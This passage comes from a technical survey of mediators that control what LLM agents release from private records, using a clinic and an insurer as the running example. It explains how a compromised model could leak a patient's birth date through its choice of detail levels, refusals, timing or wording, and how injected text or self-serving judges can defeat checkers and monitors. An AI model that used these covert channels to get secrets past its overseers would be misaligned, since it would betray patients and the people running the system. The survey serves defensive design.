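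This is an upper bound on what the choice of levels can carry. The choice carries less if some ceilings are lower or if the insurer can't distinguish two levels, as when a field is blank in the record. For the clinic's single date of birth, a claim allows three levels, or about 1.6 bits, so the same number would take 19 requests. The bound leaves out other channels, such as how long the model takes to answer. It also doesn't apply if the model writes any of the text that goes out, since even a short letter can carry far more than 12 bits.

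#### Closing the channel

The best remedy is to hide the values from the model that chooses the levels of detail. It can choose between a birth year and an age band without seeing either, so its choices can't depend on the secret, however many combinations it can choose from. The clinic must also prevent the model from seeing whether a field is blank and from retaining anything from an earlier task in which it read the file. This remedy isn't available for the model that rewrites the doctor's letter.

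Alternatively, the clinic can use the stricter rule, which leaves the model no levels to choose. The clinic can also compromise by giving the model fewer choices:

| What the model chooses | Possible outcomes | Bits per request | Requests needed for a nine-digit number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A level for each of six fields | 4,096 | 12 | 3 |
| One level for all six fields | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| Whether to send a fixed set of values | 2 | 1 | 30 |
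| Nothing, because code fixes the levels | 1 | 0 | Impossible by this route |

A cap on requests also helps, but less when the model has many choices. With 12 bits per request, a cap of two requests leaves only about 60 candidates for the nine-digit number. If the model instead chooses a single level for all six fields, the same cap leaves about 62 million.

Trusted code has to do the counting. It should count across all of the insurer's logins and include refusals, because a refusal can also carry information. A cap for each patient isn't enough if the model sees several files, since it could leak one patient's secret through requests about another.

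### Confinement and robust declassification

Butler Lampson described the general problem of confining a borrowed program in 1973, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. Even a program that can't write files or send messages could leak a customer's data. For example, its owner has to bill the customer for its use, and the program could encode the data in the amount. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel, because its purpose is to carry information to the owner. He used the term covert channel for effects not intended for communication, such as the program's load on the computer.

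The clinic's permitted levels are like the bill in that the insurer is supposed to receive them, so the clinic can't simply block them. Lampson's answer was that the customer, not the confined program, should determine what goes into such channels. At the clinic, trusted code therefore sets the level. A program's effect on the computer's load corresponds to the model's response time, which the clinic could mask by sending every reply a fixed time after the request.

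Declassification is the deliberate release of information that depends on a secret, such as a birth year computed from a full birth date. In 2001, Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed robust declassification, a test for systems that have to do this. A system passes if an attacker who can interfere with its untrusted parts learns no more than one who only watches.

With a trusted policy key, the rule r = c(k) passes because nothing the model writes affects the release. The minimum rule fails if the model has seen the data, since an attacker who controls the model can make it signal what it saw. The rule also fails, less seriously, if the model can't see the data. An uncompromised model might propose an age band for a claim, and an attacker could raise that to a birth year, gaining one level but not exceeding the ceiling. Many clinics could reasonably accept that in return for usually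 sending less.

### Related values over many requests

A series of permitted releases can together reveal forbidden information, even when the model has no choice left to make. Suppose the insurer has a research ceiling of 1 and asks for the same patient's age band every day. The answer is "30 to 39" through 13 March 2027 and "40 to 49" the next day, so the insurer learns that the patient was born on 14 March 1987. If the clinic computes the band from the birth year alone, the answer changes on 1 January instead, which still reveals the birth year.

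*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem for numbers that a system protects by adding random noise. In its example, a patient's software agent sends laboratory results to an outside diagnostic service. The patient wants the diagnosis without revealing the exact results to the service.

Their measure of protection is metric differential privacy. A noise-adding mechanism M has this property, with parameter ε, if for any two possible true values x and x′ at a distance d(x, x′), and for any set S of outputs,

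Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

When ε is small, nearby true values produce each output with almost the same probability, so an observer can hardly tell the values apart. A smaller ε requires more noise.

The protection weakens if the agent adds fresh noise to every release. Two noisy copies of one result have a combined parameter of 2ε, and an adversary who collects many copies can average the noise away. Releasing related values also weakens it, because a noisy weight and a noisy body mass index each reveal something about the weight. Some formulas make this much worse by magnifying small differences. For x between 1 and 100, a noisy 1/x can be up to about 100 times as revealing about x as the stated ε suggests.

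#### RootGuard

The researchers' system, RootGuard, adds noise only once:

1. It identifies the roots, which are the private values that the others derive from. Height and weight are roots, and body mass index is not.
2. It adds noise to each root and stores the results.
3. It answers every later request from the stored values. If the service asks for the weight again, it gets the same noisy number. If it asks for the body mass index, RootGuard computes it from the noisy height and weight.

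The guarantee follows from a standard theorem about differential privacy, which holds that calculations on noisy data can't reveal more about the original data than the noisy data already does. An adversary can therefore ask for any number of values derived from the first noisy set without learning anything more about the original.

If the service's formula is known, RootGuard can also distribute the noise more usefully. It gives root i a share of the total ε proportional to √(|hᵢ| × Dᵢ), so that roots that matter more to the diagnosis receive less noise. Here hᵢ is how fast the formula's result changes with that root, and Dᵢ is the width of the root's range.

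Anshumaan and colleagues tested whether an adversary could recover a root by asking for it repeatedly. They used eight medical formulas and data from a US national health survey. The table shows the adversary's average error, so higher figures mean better privacy.

| Requests before the final one | Fresh noise every time | RootGuard, noise spread evenly | RootGuard, noise adjusted to the formula |
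|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 22.4% | 15.1% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 22.4% | 15.1% |
| 8 | 8.6% | 22.4% | 15.1% |
| 16 | 5.9% | 22.4% | 15.1% |

RootGuard's columns don't change, as the theorem implies. The adjusted version is slightly worse than fresh noise at first, because the adversary in this test targets the root with the least noise, but it is better by the fourth request.

The diagnoses were also more accurate. In one typical setting, with ε at 0.1, the error in the medical formula's result was 7.8% with RootGuard and 20.3% with fresh noise. The share of wrong risk classifications, with near misses counting half on three-level scales, was 7.0% with RootGuard and 15.7% with fresh noise. The comparison somewhat favors RootGuard because both methods had the same total ε, and RootGuard uses all of it on the roots at the start. On average, each root therefore got more than twice the ε of a single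 fresh release, so a service that asked only once would learn more from RootGuard. RootGuard also needs the total ε to be set before the length of the conversation is known.

When a language model, GPT-5.4 nano, ran the conversations, the errors were close to those in the simulation. The other side's software could read every reply in 21,600 sessions covering all the settings. But this model held the patient's true results and called the noise-adding tools itself. A compromised model could skip the tools and write the true numbers in its reply, so a mediator that treats its model as untrusted would have to keep both the results and the tools in trusted code.

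RootGuard depends on the system identifying every root correctly, and its tests cover only numbers, not text. Noise would also be wrong for the clinic's claims, because an insurer entitled to a birth year needs the true one. But the clinic can still derive every release from a single stored value. For research, it could store "born 1980 to 1989" and answer every request with that, because a decade of birth never changes, unlike an age band.

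## Withholding by default when something fails

A mediator has several parts, and any of them can fail in the middle of a request. A fail-closed mediator then sends no data. The clinic has to plan for at least five kinds of failure:

- *Malformed output.* The model should propose a level from 0 to 3 but writes "2, or 3 if urgent".
- *An unknown label.* The clinic has added a field to its records and nobody has classified it.
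- *A timeout.* The model or the database takes too long to answer.
- *An unavailable checker.* The program that reads each doctor's letter before it goes out has crashed.
- *A missing rule.* No row in the table of ceilings matches the policy key.

All five can happen by accident. An adversary may also be able to cause some of them, most easily the first, because a compromised model can output any text.

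### One release function

A programmer who handles each failure separately will probably forget one. It is safer to start from a refusal and let a single line of code replace it:

```
FALLBACK = "We can't provide this. Call the records office to ask for a review."

release(request):
    answer = FALLBACK
    try, for at most 10 seconds:
        key = build_key(request)          # fails if a fact or label is unknown
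        ceiling = look_up(key)            # fails if no row matches
        m = ask_model(request)
        if m is not 0, 1, 2 or 3: fail
        level = min(ceiling, m)
        if level is 0: fail
        draft = project(stored_value, level)
        if check(draft, key) is not "pass": fail
        write_log(key, level)
        answer = draft
    on any failure or timeout:
        answer = FALLBACK
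    send(answer)                          # to an address in the clinic's records
```

The code reaches "answer = draft" only if every earlier step has succeeded. The checker has to return "pass", so no response counts as a failure. The code writes the log entry before releasing the answer, so if the disk is full, it refuses the release instead of disclosing data without a record. No other part of the system may call "send".

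The fallback is a constant in the trusted code. If the model wrote the refusals, a compromised model could put the patient's birthday in them. Even if it only chose from eight fixed refusals, it could signal three bits each time. A failure produces the same message as level 0, so the model can't achieve anything by writing nonsense that it couldn't achieve by proposing 0.

### The same failures in a fail-open mediator

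A fail-open mediator carries on when a part fails.

| Failure | Fail-closed | Fail-open |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes "2, or 3 if urgent" | Fallback | Software picks out a number, perhaps the 3 |
| Nobody has classified the field | Fallback | Software treats the field as harmless |
| The check takes too long | Fallback | The draft goes out unchecked |
| The checker has crashed | Fallback | All drafts go out unchecked until someone restarts it |
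| No row matches the key | Fallback | Software finds no prohibition and sends the data |

Designers choose fail-open behaviour to keep a service running. That can be right when a delay would do more harm than a leak, as when an emergency doctor needs to know a patient's allergies, whereas an insurer can wait for a birth year. In a fail-open design, an adversary who can't get a draft past a working checker can try to crash it. Some systems mix fail-open and fail-closed behaviour, as NOMOS does when a fact is missing.

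### A tutor that withholds the answer

The most detailed test of a fixed fallback comes from education. In *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, Kadir (2026) built a guard for a language model that teaches mathematics. The model can work out the answer to a student's problem, and the guard is supposed to stop it from revealing the answer or the decisive step too early. The paper is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the judges used for its main results are all Gemini models.

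Trusted software first picks one of five contracts for the reply, which range from asking the student for the next step to giving a worked answer. A worked answer requires an authorisation for that particular problem, from an instructor's record, for example. The model then writes a reply, y. Under contract a, the student receives

- y, if the checker C accepts it and, in high-assurance mode, the verifier V does too;
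- F, a fixed fallback for contract a, otherwise.

C is ordinary software that looks for the answer, numbers derived from it, equations and signs of encoding. V is a language model that reads the whole conversation and the reference solution. If V returns an error, the student gets a fallback. The contract alone determines which of several fallbacks is used, so the model can't choose between them.

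Kadir passed the same 599 Gemini 3.5 replies through different versions of the guard. Three Gemini models then judged the results for leaks, but weren't told which version each result came from. The last row is a separate comparison, in which a program with no language model gave every student a templated hint about a subgoal.

| What the student receives | Replies replaced | Flagged by most judges | Flagged by at least one judge | Helpfulness (1 to 2) |
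|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's replies, unguarded | 0 | 181 | 392 | 1.918 |
| Checker and fallback | 503 | 11 | 254 | 1.390 |
| Checker, verifier and fallback | 505 | 14 | 248 | 1.383 |
| Strict guard | 581 | 0 | 237 | 1.298 |
| Template hints, no guard | – | 0 | 54 | 1.370 |

The strict guard removed every leak that most judges had flagged, but it did so by replacing 97% of the replies. The model therefore contributed almost nothing, and the template program was more helpful and less likely to worry a judge. If a mediator's fallback replaces nearly everything, its designer should consider leaving the model out.

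The fallback accounts for most of the improvement. The checker and fallback cut the number of flagged replies from 181 to 11. The verifier then read the 96 replies that the checker had passed and blocked two more, yet the number of flagged replies rose to 14. Since only two replies had changed, at least one of the three extra flags must come from judges rating identical text differently. The judges were also oversensitive. Only 18 of the model's own replies got through the strict guard, so at least 219 of the 237 replies that raised concern from a judge were fixed fallbacks.

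#### Encoded answers

The checker did badly on disguised answers. On a first set of 200 cases, which the study's author had written and labelled, it caught 40% of the leaks and correctly passed only 20% of the harmless replies. After it was revised to fit those cases, it scored 100% on both measures. On 200 new cases with encoded answers, it caught none of the leaks and passed 97% of the harmless replies, while the verifier caught 83% and passed 96%. So fail-closed code guarantees that rejected replies are withheld, but not that the checker rejects the right ones.

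#### The prospective test

Kadir then set the problems, attacks, judges and analysis in advance and had the plan timestamped. The first attempt ended early because all 38 calls to the verifier returned an error. This is the "unavailable checker" failure, for which the guard always sends a fallback. No answers would leak, but people using the system would learn little mathematics.

The second attempt used 40 new problems and 12 kinds of attack, giving 480 conversations and 800 replies. The full guard reduced the number of conversations with a majority-flagged leak from 42 to 8, a drop of 7.1 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 13.1). It sent a fallback for 336 of the 800 replies. Attacks that adapted over several turns accounted for six of the eight remaining leaks but only a third of the conversations. Six of the eight also involved the same problem.

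Seven of the eight conversations also leaked without the guard. The eighth leaked only after the guard inserted a fallback message. The paper doesn't explain why, and the judge may have been inconsistent. But a fixed message can also reveal information in some contexts, so a designer should test the fallback like any other output.

A later human check suggests that the automatic judges missed most leaks. Three raters read 240 texts from 120 of the conversations, with and without the guard. Leaving out the texts they couldn't settle, a majority of raters saw a leak in 32 of 117 unguarded texts and 16 of 119 guarded ones. A majority of the automatic judges caught only about 5 of these 48 leaks. The exact rates are uncertain because the raters often disagreed and Kadir added this analysis after the main one. Both methods still found that the guard reduced leaks substantially, but the human results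 suggest that "8 of 480" is too optimistic.

The guard made no errors in 100 authorisation tests, where it only had to consult a record. It accepted all 60 legitimate requests and rejected all 20 from students who merely claimed permission, as well as all 20 that used permission for a different problem.

### Causing refusals on purpose

Anyone who can make a fail-closed mediator fail can make it refuse requests. Text hidden in a referral letter might cause the model to write invalid output whenever it reads that patient's file, and the mediator would then refuse the release. If all requesters share one checker, a requester who overloads it can stop releases to everyone else. Zhang (2026), whose paper *Agent libOS* describes a system for running agents safely, concedes that hostile text can still trigger repeated denials and use up an agent's budget.

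The clinic can reduce the damage by giving each login its own quota of model time, so that one insurer's failures don't use up another's quota. It could also have trusted code send the birth year when the model fails on a claim, as the stricter rule always does. The model could then no longer block a claim by failing, but an insurer that would normally get only an age band could get the birth year by making the model fail. The clinic has to decide whether that extra disclosure is worse than unpaid claims.

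The tutor study used a fallback of this kind when a student was authorised to see the answer. The model gave the answer in 14 of 20 tests, and the fixed fallback supplied it in the other six. A doctor's letter has no such fallback, because ordinary software can't write the letter.

### Learning from a refusal

A refusal can also reveal a secret. Suppose the clinic's checker blocks any letter that mentions a condition the policy hides from insurers, and 100 of the clinic's 2,000 letters mention it. If the checker is as accurate as Kadir's verifier was on the fresh cases, it blocks 83 of those 100 letters and 76 of the other 1,900. An insurer that sees a refusal and knows the rule can raise its estimate that the patient has the condition from 5% to 52% (83 out of 159). The fallback's wording doesn't matter, because the insurer learns this from the refusal itself.

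The clinic can avoid this by basing the decision to refuse only on the policy key, not on the record's contents. For letters, it could send every insurer a short form filled in from fixed fields. It could instead pass a blocked letter to a staff member, who removes the passage and sends the rest. But the delay would then reveal that the patient's letter had been blocked, unless the clinic delayed all letters equally.

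Using different messages for different failures leaks more than a single fallback does. The insurer can learn from "no such patient" that someone isn't on the clinic's list, and from "not permitted" that they are. The single fallback hides this difference, provided it also takes the same time in both cases. Zhang's Agent libOS has a similar safeguard for outside services. It checks whether the caller may use a service before looking up the service's hidden details, so an unauthorised caller can't learn them from how the request fails.

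Uniform refusals frustrate honest users, because a claims handler who mistypes a claim number gets the same message as someone trying to extract birth dates. The log can record the real reason for clinic staff to read, so the fallback message lists the records office as a contact.

### Recovering from an unknown label

Many refusals happen because nobody has labelled a piece of data, and a system can often fix this before it has to refuse. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that, much like FIDES, labels data with who may read it and how far to trust it.

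APPA doesn't guess when a label is missing. It records the source as unknown and lets the agent go on working with the data. If the clinic's agent reads an unlabelled scan, it can still use the scan for an internal note. The question comes up only when the agent tries to do something that depends on the answer, such as sending a summary to the claims office:

1. APPA looks for a *cast*, which is a piece of trusted code that the clinic has registered to work out labels for that kind of source.
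2. The cast examines the scan and returns a label.
3. APPA compares this label with a ceiling that the clinic set for the cast in advance.
4. If the label is within the ceiling, APPA adds it to the restrictions already in force and checks the summary against the result. If there is no cast, or the cast fails or exceeds its ceiling, APPA refuses.

Suppose the cast's ceiling allows clinic staff and the claims office to read a scan. A faulty cast still can't let the marketing department read it, but it could wrongly let the claims office read a scan that only the patient's doctor should read. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that working with unknown labels never permits anything that full labelling would have forbidden, but they assume that every cast returns a label at least as strict as the true one.

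#### Refusals with a way forward

When APPA refuses an action, it tells the agent which permitted steps would clear the problem. There are four kinds:

- completing a prerequisite, such as filing a record of the disclosure;
- getting an authorised person or program to approve this one call;
- applying a registered transformation to the data, such as redaction, or a cast;
- doing the sensitive reading in a temporary branch of the conversation, so that the main conversation doesn't take on its restrictions.

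Reading more data never helps, because each new source can only tighten the label.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested this on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks they designed together with the system. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, the agent completed 88% of its runs. It completed 35% when they removed the suggested steps, and 56.5% when they removed the branches instead. No attack succeeded in any of the three versions. They ran the full version earlier than the other two, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but the gap is large. SecureClaw's messages suggesting a permitted alternative had a similar but smaller effect.

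No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs across three models and two benchmarks. On AgentThreatBench, the benchmark the team hadn't designed, APPA completed 64% to 77% of tasks, compared with 83% to 98% for an agent with no defence. In another test, which is close to the clinic's problem, agents were asked to send records to people who were entitled to them and to people who weren't. APPA withheld all 30 unauthorised deliveries and completed 24 of the 30 authorised ones. Two configurations of FIDES withheld all 60, because their policies didn't link each record to its permitted recipients. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote those policies, so the result doesn't show that FIDES must behave this way.

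APPA gives its list of remedies to the agent. A data-release mediator shouldn't pass that list on to the requester, because the list would describe the policy and might reveal what the record contains. Branches can also leak information, even if they return their findings in a fixed form, such as one item from a short list. Kravchenko and colleagues note that such an answer is still a low-bandwidth channel, like the clinic's levels.

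### One approval for one release

Sometimes a requester has a good reason to want more than the table allows. The clinic might have two patients with the same name, both born in 1987, and the insurer may need the full date of birth to pay the right claim. A clerk could raise the ceiling for an hour, but that would also raise it for every other request under that key.

Agent libOS has a narrower exception. When data is too sensitive for a recipient's ordinary clearance, the system can ask a person to approve a single release. Zhang ties that approval to the exact content, the recipient, the versions of the source records, their labels, the task's limits and a deadline. As with SecureClaw's approvals, a compromised model can't change the recipient afterwards. The approval also lapses if someone corrects the patient's record before the release.

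The approval doesn't change the data's label, so the next request for the date needs a new approval. Each recipient also has a maximum sensitivity that no approval can exceed, and approval doesn't make untrustworthy data count as trustworthy.

Agent libOS also plans for a crash during the release. Before contacting the outside service, it records what it is about to do and reserves the approval. There are then three possibilities:

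| What the system knows afterwards | What happens to the approval |
|---|---|
| The release never started | The system can restore it |
| The release finished | The system uses it up |
| The release may or may not have happened | The system uses it up and doesn't resend automatically |

The third case matters most, because the message may have arrived even if no reply comes back. If the connection drops after the clinic sends the date, somebody has to find out whether the claims office received it before anyone sends it again. This is cautious, but it creates another way to cause refusals, because anyone who can interrupt the connection can use up approvals.

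Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks in which the system made 119 attempts to affect files, services and other resources. None was unauthorised, and the system didn't wrongly deny any. It also correctly handled all six simulated crashes in the main recovery test. All 12 runs with a real model were safe and completed their tasks. These tests are small, and the scripted ones show how the software behaves under plans its author wrote. They don't measure whether people approve the right releases.

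Human review may be the weakest part, because military reviewers readily came to approve messages without reading them. If the clinic sent every refusal to a person, a refusal rate like the tutor's (336 of 800 turns) would overwhelm the records office. Exact approvals work best when the table already covers ordinary requests and exceptions are rare.

### Telling a failed check from one that never ran

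A release function has to determine whether a check actually ran. This can be hard in the software that runs a language model, because that software processes many users' requests in one batch and skips steps to save time. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a release gate built for this setting. Its checks examine activations, the numbers inside a model as it produces text, for signs that the model is writing something harmful.

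The gate holds the response until generation ends and gives every request one of three outcomes:

- *Execution failed.* The software missed a required observation or didn't run a check that was due. The user gets a fixed refusal.
- *Not reached.* The response ended before the point at which the policy runs its check. The operator decides in advance whether to release such responses or refuse them.
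- *Completed.* Every check ran, and the gate follows the decision.

A simpler design with only "blocked" and "not blocked" would treat the first two outcomes as permission. Distinguishing the outcomes also avoids some needless refusals, because a response that legitimately ended early doesn't have to count as a failure.

Zhang and colleagues tested the gate by removing all observations from 384 requests and one observation from each of another 32. All 416 requests received the fixed refusal. The software also would not start in any of 11 unsupported configurations.

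In another test, they removed the two mechanisms that keep each user's results separate in a batch, but left the detectors and the rules unchanged. One policy could not detect the failure. Of its 1,704 decisions, 904 changed, and it released 878 responses to harmful requests that the intact system had refused. A second policy checked whether its own observations were complete and refused the affected requests.

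With the gate working normally and the second policy in force, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench benchmark fell from 39.4% to 3.3%. Refusals of safe but alarming-sounding questions rose from 0.8% to 3.1%, and the policy intervened in 2.2% of 3,042 ordinary requests. The tutor's guard disrupted legitimate use far more, though the tasks are too different to compare directly.

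A clinic could adopt the three outcomes more easily than the checks. The second policy checks a response after 64 tokens, and "14 March 1987" is much shorter than that, so the clinic would have to refuse any response that ended earlier or check it at the end. Zhang and colleagues also assume that nobody has compromised the model. A hostile supplier could train a model whose activations look harmless while it writes out a patient's date of birth, and the gate would still correctly record that every check had run.

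## Checking text that the model has written

A doctor's letter is the hardest thing for the clinic to release safely, because a model has to choose the words. A date of birth has four permitted versions, and the clinic can decide in advance who may have each one. It can't do that for a letter, because a letter with 100 places where either of two words would work has 2¹⁰⁰ versions. The model could encode any of the roughly 40,000 possible dates of birth in 16 such choices, since 2¹⁶ is 65,536.

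The clinic therefore has to check each letter after the model has written it. A fixed check, like the word lists in the older mail guards, finds only the wordings a programmer anticipated. Kadir's code checker for the mathematics tutor had the same weakness and caught none of the encoded answers in a new set of cases. SecureClaw's handles avoid the problem when a model can pass a document along without reading it, but a model has to read a letter to rewrite it.

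### A fixed call and a composed email

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an add-on that lets an agent send email. Its code always makes the same call, `send_email(body)`, and the model fills in the body by following written instructions. In a harmless version, the instructions supply a fixed template. In a malicious version, they direct the model to include a password from the private text it has been reading. The code is identical, so a reviewer who examines only the code must reach the same verdict on both versions. Li and colleagues prove more generally that if the evidence available in advance can't distinguish a safe version from a leaking one, a reviewer who must never approve a leak has to check both versions every time they run.

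At the clinic, the code that releases a birth year takes the destination from the contract records and the value from a projection, so a programmer who reads that code knows everything it can send. The code that sends a letter fixes only the address, so reading it doesn't tell the programmer what the letter could say.

PACE checks each call after its body is written and immediately before it runs. It searches the body for registered private values, both in their original form and in a fixed list of encodings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this search misses paraphrases, translations and values split into pieces. Their formal guarantees also exclude text that the model has recomposed, unless the system can trace the text's source.

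A stricter approach treats anything the model writes after seeing private data as private, so it doesn't depend on reading the text. One part of PACE comes close to this by tracing which data could have influenced an unsafe call and blocking the call if any of that data is private or untrusted. When Li and colleagues ran this part alone on a sample of AgentDojo tasks, no attack succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 76.8% to 13.6%. Adding a second check, on whether the user's request authorised the action, restored many of the blocked calls and raised completion to 65.2%. A clinic that used only the strict approach would send hardly any letters, so a person or a program has to judge what each letter discloses.

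### GuardianAgentFlow

Yang and colleagues give that judgement to several models in GuardianAgentFlow, which holds each request that a person or their software agent is about to send to a website. The possible decisions, from least to most strict, are allow, transform and deny. One model reads the website's privacy policy and the request, and proposes a decision. Another looks for restrictions in the user's instruction. Ordinary software then takes the stricter of the two results.

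| User's instruction | Restriction check | Policy model | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not send this request" | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| "Send it without my number" | Transform | Allow | Transform |
| No restriction | Allow | Transform | Transform |
| No restriction | Allow | Allow | Allow |

"Allow" sends the original request unchanged, and "deny" sends nothing. "Transform" starts a loop:

1. The policy model has already listed the items to protect and the items the task requires. If the user asked to leave something out, software adds it to the protected list and drops any required item that contains it.
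2. A rewriting model removes the protected items and tries to keep the required ones.
3. A checking model reads the draft and quotes any passage that still gives something away. Software ignores a finding if the quoted words aren't in the draft or don't match a protected item.
4. If the checker's confidence in a remaining problem is 0.6 or more, the rewriting model tries again with the findings in front of it. It gets at most three rounds.
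5. Software can delete leftover phrases. The draft goes out only if it passes a final reading by the checking model and a search by software for protected strings.

In one example, a user asks an agent to answer his father's question about his day. The agent's draft mentions tomorrow's court appearance, which is on the protected list. The first rewrite changes this to an "appointment scheduled for tomorrow". The checking model quotes those words, and the second rewrite drops the appointment but keeps the news that the day is going well. When Yang and colleagues removed the checking model, the message that went out included the appointment.

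#### Results with an uncompromised model

Yang and colleagues tested the system on 579 invented web requests. People had judged that the user wanted to send 202 of them unchanged, remove details from 264 before sending them, and not send the other 113. A rewritten request counted as correct if the private strings were gone and the required phrases remained.

| Method | Details removed, rest sent | Withheld as asked | All 579 |
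|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-matching rules | 0.0% | 8.0% | 36.5% |
| Model that reads the whole website policy | 30.8% | 91.7% | 66.8% |
| One call to a model that decides and rewrites | 82.3% | 82.3% | 88.5% |
| GuardianAgentFlow | 92.8% | 99.1% | 96.5% |

Every method correctly sent the 202 requests that needed no change, so those requests account for nearly all of the pattern rules' score. Without its checking model, GuardianAgentFlow scored 93.6%.

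The instructions were hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues had designed 200 requests to mean "do not send", but reviewers read 67 of them as permission to send a cleaned-up version. "Do not send my private details", for example, may well mean that everything else can be sent. The reviewers reached no majority on another 20, which the test left out.

The results were weaker on PrivacyLens, a benchmark in which an agent writes messages after reading private material. Over 453 cases, GuardianAgentFlow reduced the share of messages that leaked from 35.0% to 16.6%, while the share judged helpful fell from 86.0% to 82.9%. When a different model judged one of the runs, the leakage rate was 22.3%. The private facts in PrivacyLens are often events and circumstances, which are harder to remove than a phone number. A doctor's letter contains many such facts, so a clinic should expect results closer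 to these than to the 96.5%.

#### Results to expect from a compromised one

In GuardianAgentFlow, if the checking model's answer is malformed, software gives the draft the worst possible score and blocks it. This does not protect against a compromised model, which would answer in the right format.

The model could do the most damage at the first decision. If the policy model proposes "allow" and the restriction check finds nothing, software sends the original request, and neither the rewriting model nor the checking model reads it (the last row of the table of decisions). An adversary who controls the policy model can cause this whenever the user hasn't stated a restriction that the system recognises.

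The restriction check is partly independent because it reads the user's instruction separately from the website's text. It also uses fixed rules for explicit refusals alongside its model, so an instruction like "Do not send this request" should hold even if every model is compromised. An instruction like "Leave out my number" has less protection because a model has to detect it. If an agent wrote the outgoing request, software enforces only refusals of the whole request at this step and leaves instructions to omit details to the policy model.

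A compromised checking model could pass a draft by reporting no problems. Software would still search the draft for protected strings, but it would miss paraphrases. The policy model also supplies most of the list of protected items and could leave out the important ones.

Yang and colleagues don't claim that their design withstands this, since they place the local mediation service inside the trusted boundary. All 180 of their planted injections failed, but they also failed against the single model call, so the extra stages may not be what stopped them.

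The clinic could close the largest gap by adding a third vote from trusted code. The code's table would return "deny" for marketing and "transform" for claims, and the strictest of the three votes would win. A false "allow" then couldn't send a letter to marketing or let a claims letter skip the checks. As with the minimum rule, adding a vote is safe because it can only make the outcome stricter. But once a claims letter enters the loop, its secrecy still depends on the models that rewrite and check it.

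### A checker that answers in one word

In Shim and colleagues' FlowSeal, the agent can't control whether its messages are checked. Ordinary code intercepts every outgoing message and looks up the recipient. It lets through messages to people the data's owner has approved and stops messages to people on a blocked list. For any other recipient, the code calls a separate language model, which sees the relevant private records and the proposed message but not the conversation that led to it. This model answers SAFE or BLOCKED and gives no reasons, because reasons could reveal the records.

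Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly returns SAFE. The proof is sound, but it relies entirely on the checker to detect paraphrases, and they report that the checker fails mainly on paraphrases. The checker also blocks some harmless messages that mention a record without revealing its contents.

To measure how much depends on the checker, they replaced it with a fixed answer and ran one of their attacks again.

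| Checker | Sensitive items leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Always BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The "always SAFE" row also estimates the leakage if only the checker were compromised. Leakage was 28.4% with no interception, so interception contributes little without a sound checker. A compromised agent would probably leak far more, because part of the remaining protection comes from instructions that the agent follows.

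The "always BLOCKED" row scores zero because every recipient in the test was unknown and the data's owners ignored requests for consent. In a separate test where owners agreed to share the data when asked, FlowSeal disclosed only 32.7% of the items it should have, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for prompt-based defences, mainly because its agent asked for consent less often. That would be a serious problem for an insurer with a valid claim.

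### A sound approval of the wrong text

Suppose the clinic's checker approves a letter, and another model then polishes the wording. The approval shouldn't carry over to the new version. *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) studies Lightcap, a system that enforces this. When a model approves an answer, software ties the approval to the request, the rules and a digest of the exact text, much as SecureClaw does. Alpay and Alpay prove that this leaves an adversary practically no chance of using one text's approval for another.

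The proof holds even if the model is wrong. If the model approves a bad answer, the software publishes exactly that answer. Alpay and Alpay call this semantic false approval, and they measured how often the system's checker made this mistake. They used 900 answers in which people had marked any statement that the source documents didn't support. Of these, 302 had at least one such statement and 598 had none. They ran the production checker on three sizes of the Ministral model, and also tested the largest with a simpler prompt to check only whether the documents supported every factual claim.

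| Checker | Unsupported answers accepted, of 302 | Supported answers kept | Unsupported share of what it published |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, publish everything | 302 | 100% | 33.6% |
| Production checker, smallest model | 301 | 98.3% | 33.9% |
| Production checker, largest model | 291 | 95.2% | 33.8% |
| Simpler prompt, largest model | 41 | 66.9% | 9.3% |

The production checker accepted good and bad answers at almost the same rate, so it was useless for this purpose. A larger model barely helped. The simpler prompt helped a great deal, but with it the checker rejected a third of the good answers. These checkers judged factual support, not privacy, so the clinic can't take its own error rate from the table. It would have to measure its checker on letters that people had labelled.

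The text under review can also influence the checker. Alpay and Alpay appended each of three fixed passages to 30 answers. With the simpler prompt, the checker had accepted 23 of the original answers. It accepted 27, 25 or 7 of the 30 after a passage was added, depending on the passage. None of the answers it had originally rejected was unsupported, so the test couldn't show whether such a passage can get an unsupported answer accepted.

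Rewriting gives a weak checker more chances to make a mistake. In another test, a small model answered 100 questions and a larger one revised the answers. The checker approved 65 of the original answers, and the system replaced each of these with its revision if the checker approved that too. The replacements corrected three wrong answers but introduced errors into nine right ones. The error rate among the 65 rose from 18.5% to 27.7%, though the sample is too small to rule out chance. The scoring was also strict, counting a full date as wrong if the reference gave only the year.

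The approval record left out the version of the evidence, so when Alpay and Alpay changed the evidence after approval, the system still accepted all 65 approved answers for publication. At the clinic, an approved letter could still go out after the patient had withdrawn her consent or a doctor had corrected the file. Adding the evidence's version to the approval, as Agent libOS does, fixes this but doesn't make the checker better at judging text.

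### Checking one claim at a time

The checkers in GuardianAgentFlow and FlowSeal look for forbidden content. A checker can instead remove every statement that the sender has not been given permission to make. This applies fail-safe defaults to prose, because it also removes statements that nobody anticipated.

He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, specify such a system for agents that keep long-term memories. They want to stop an agent from telling a user "You asked me to share this" when the request actually came from a hostile document. The system works as follows:

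1. It splits a draft into separate claims about the agent, the user or people they deal with, and puts each claim into a structured form.
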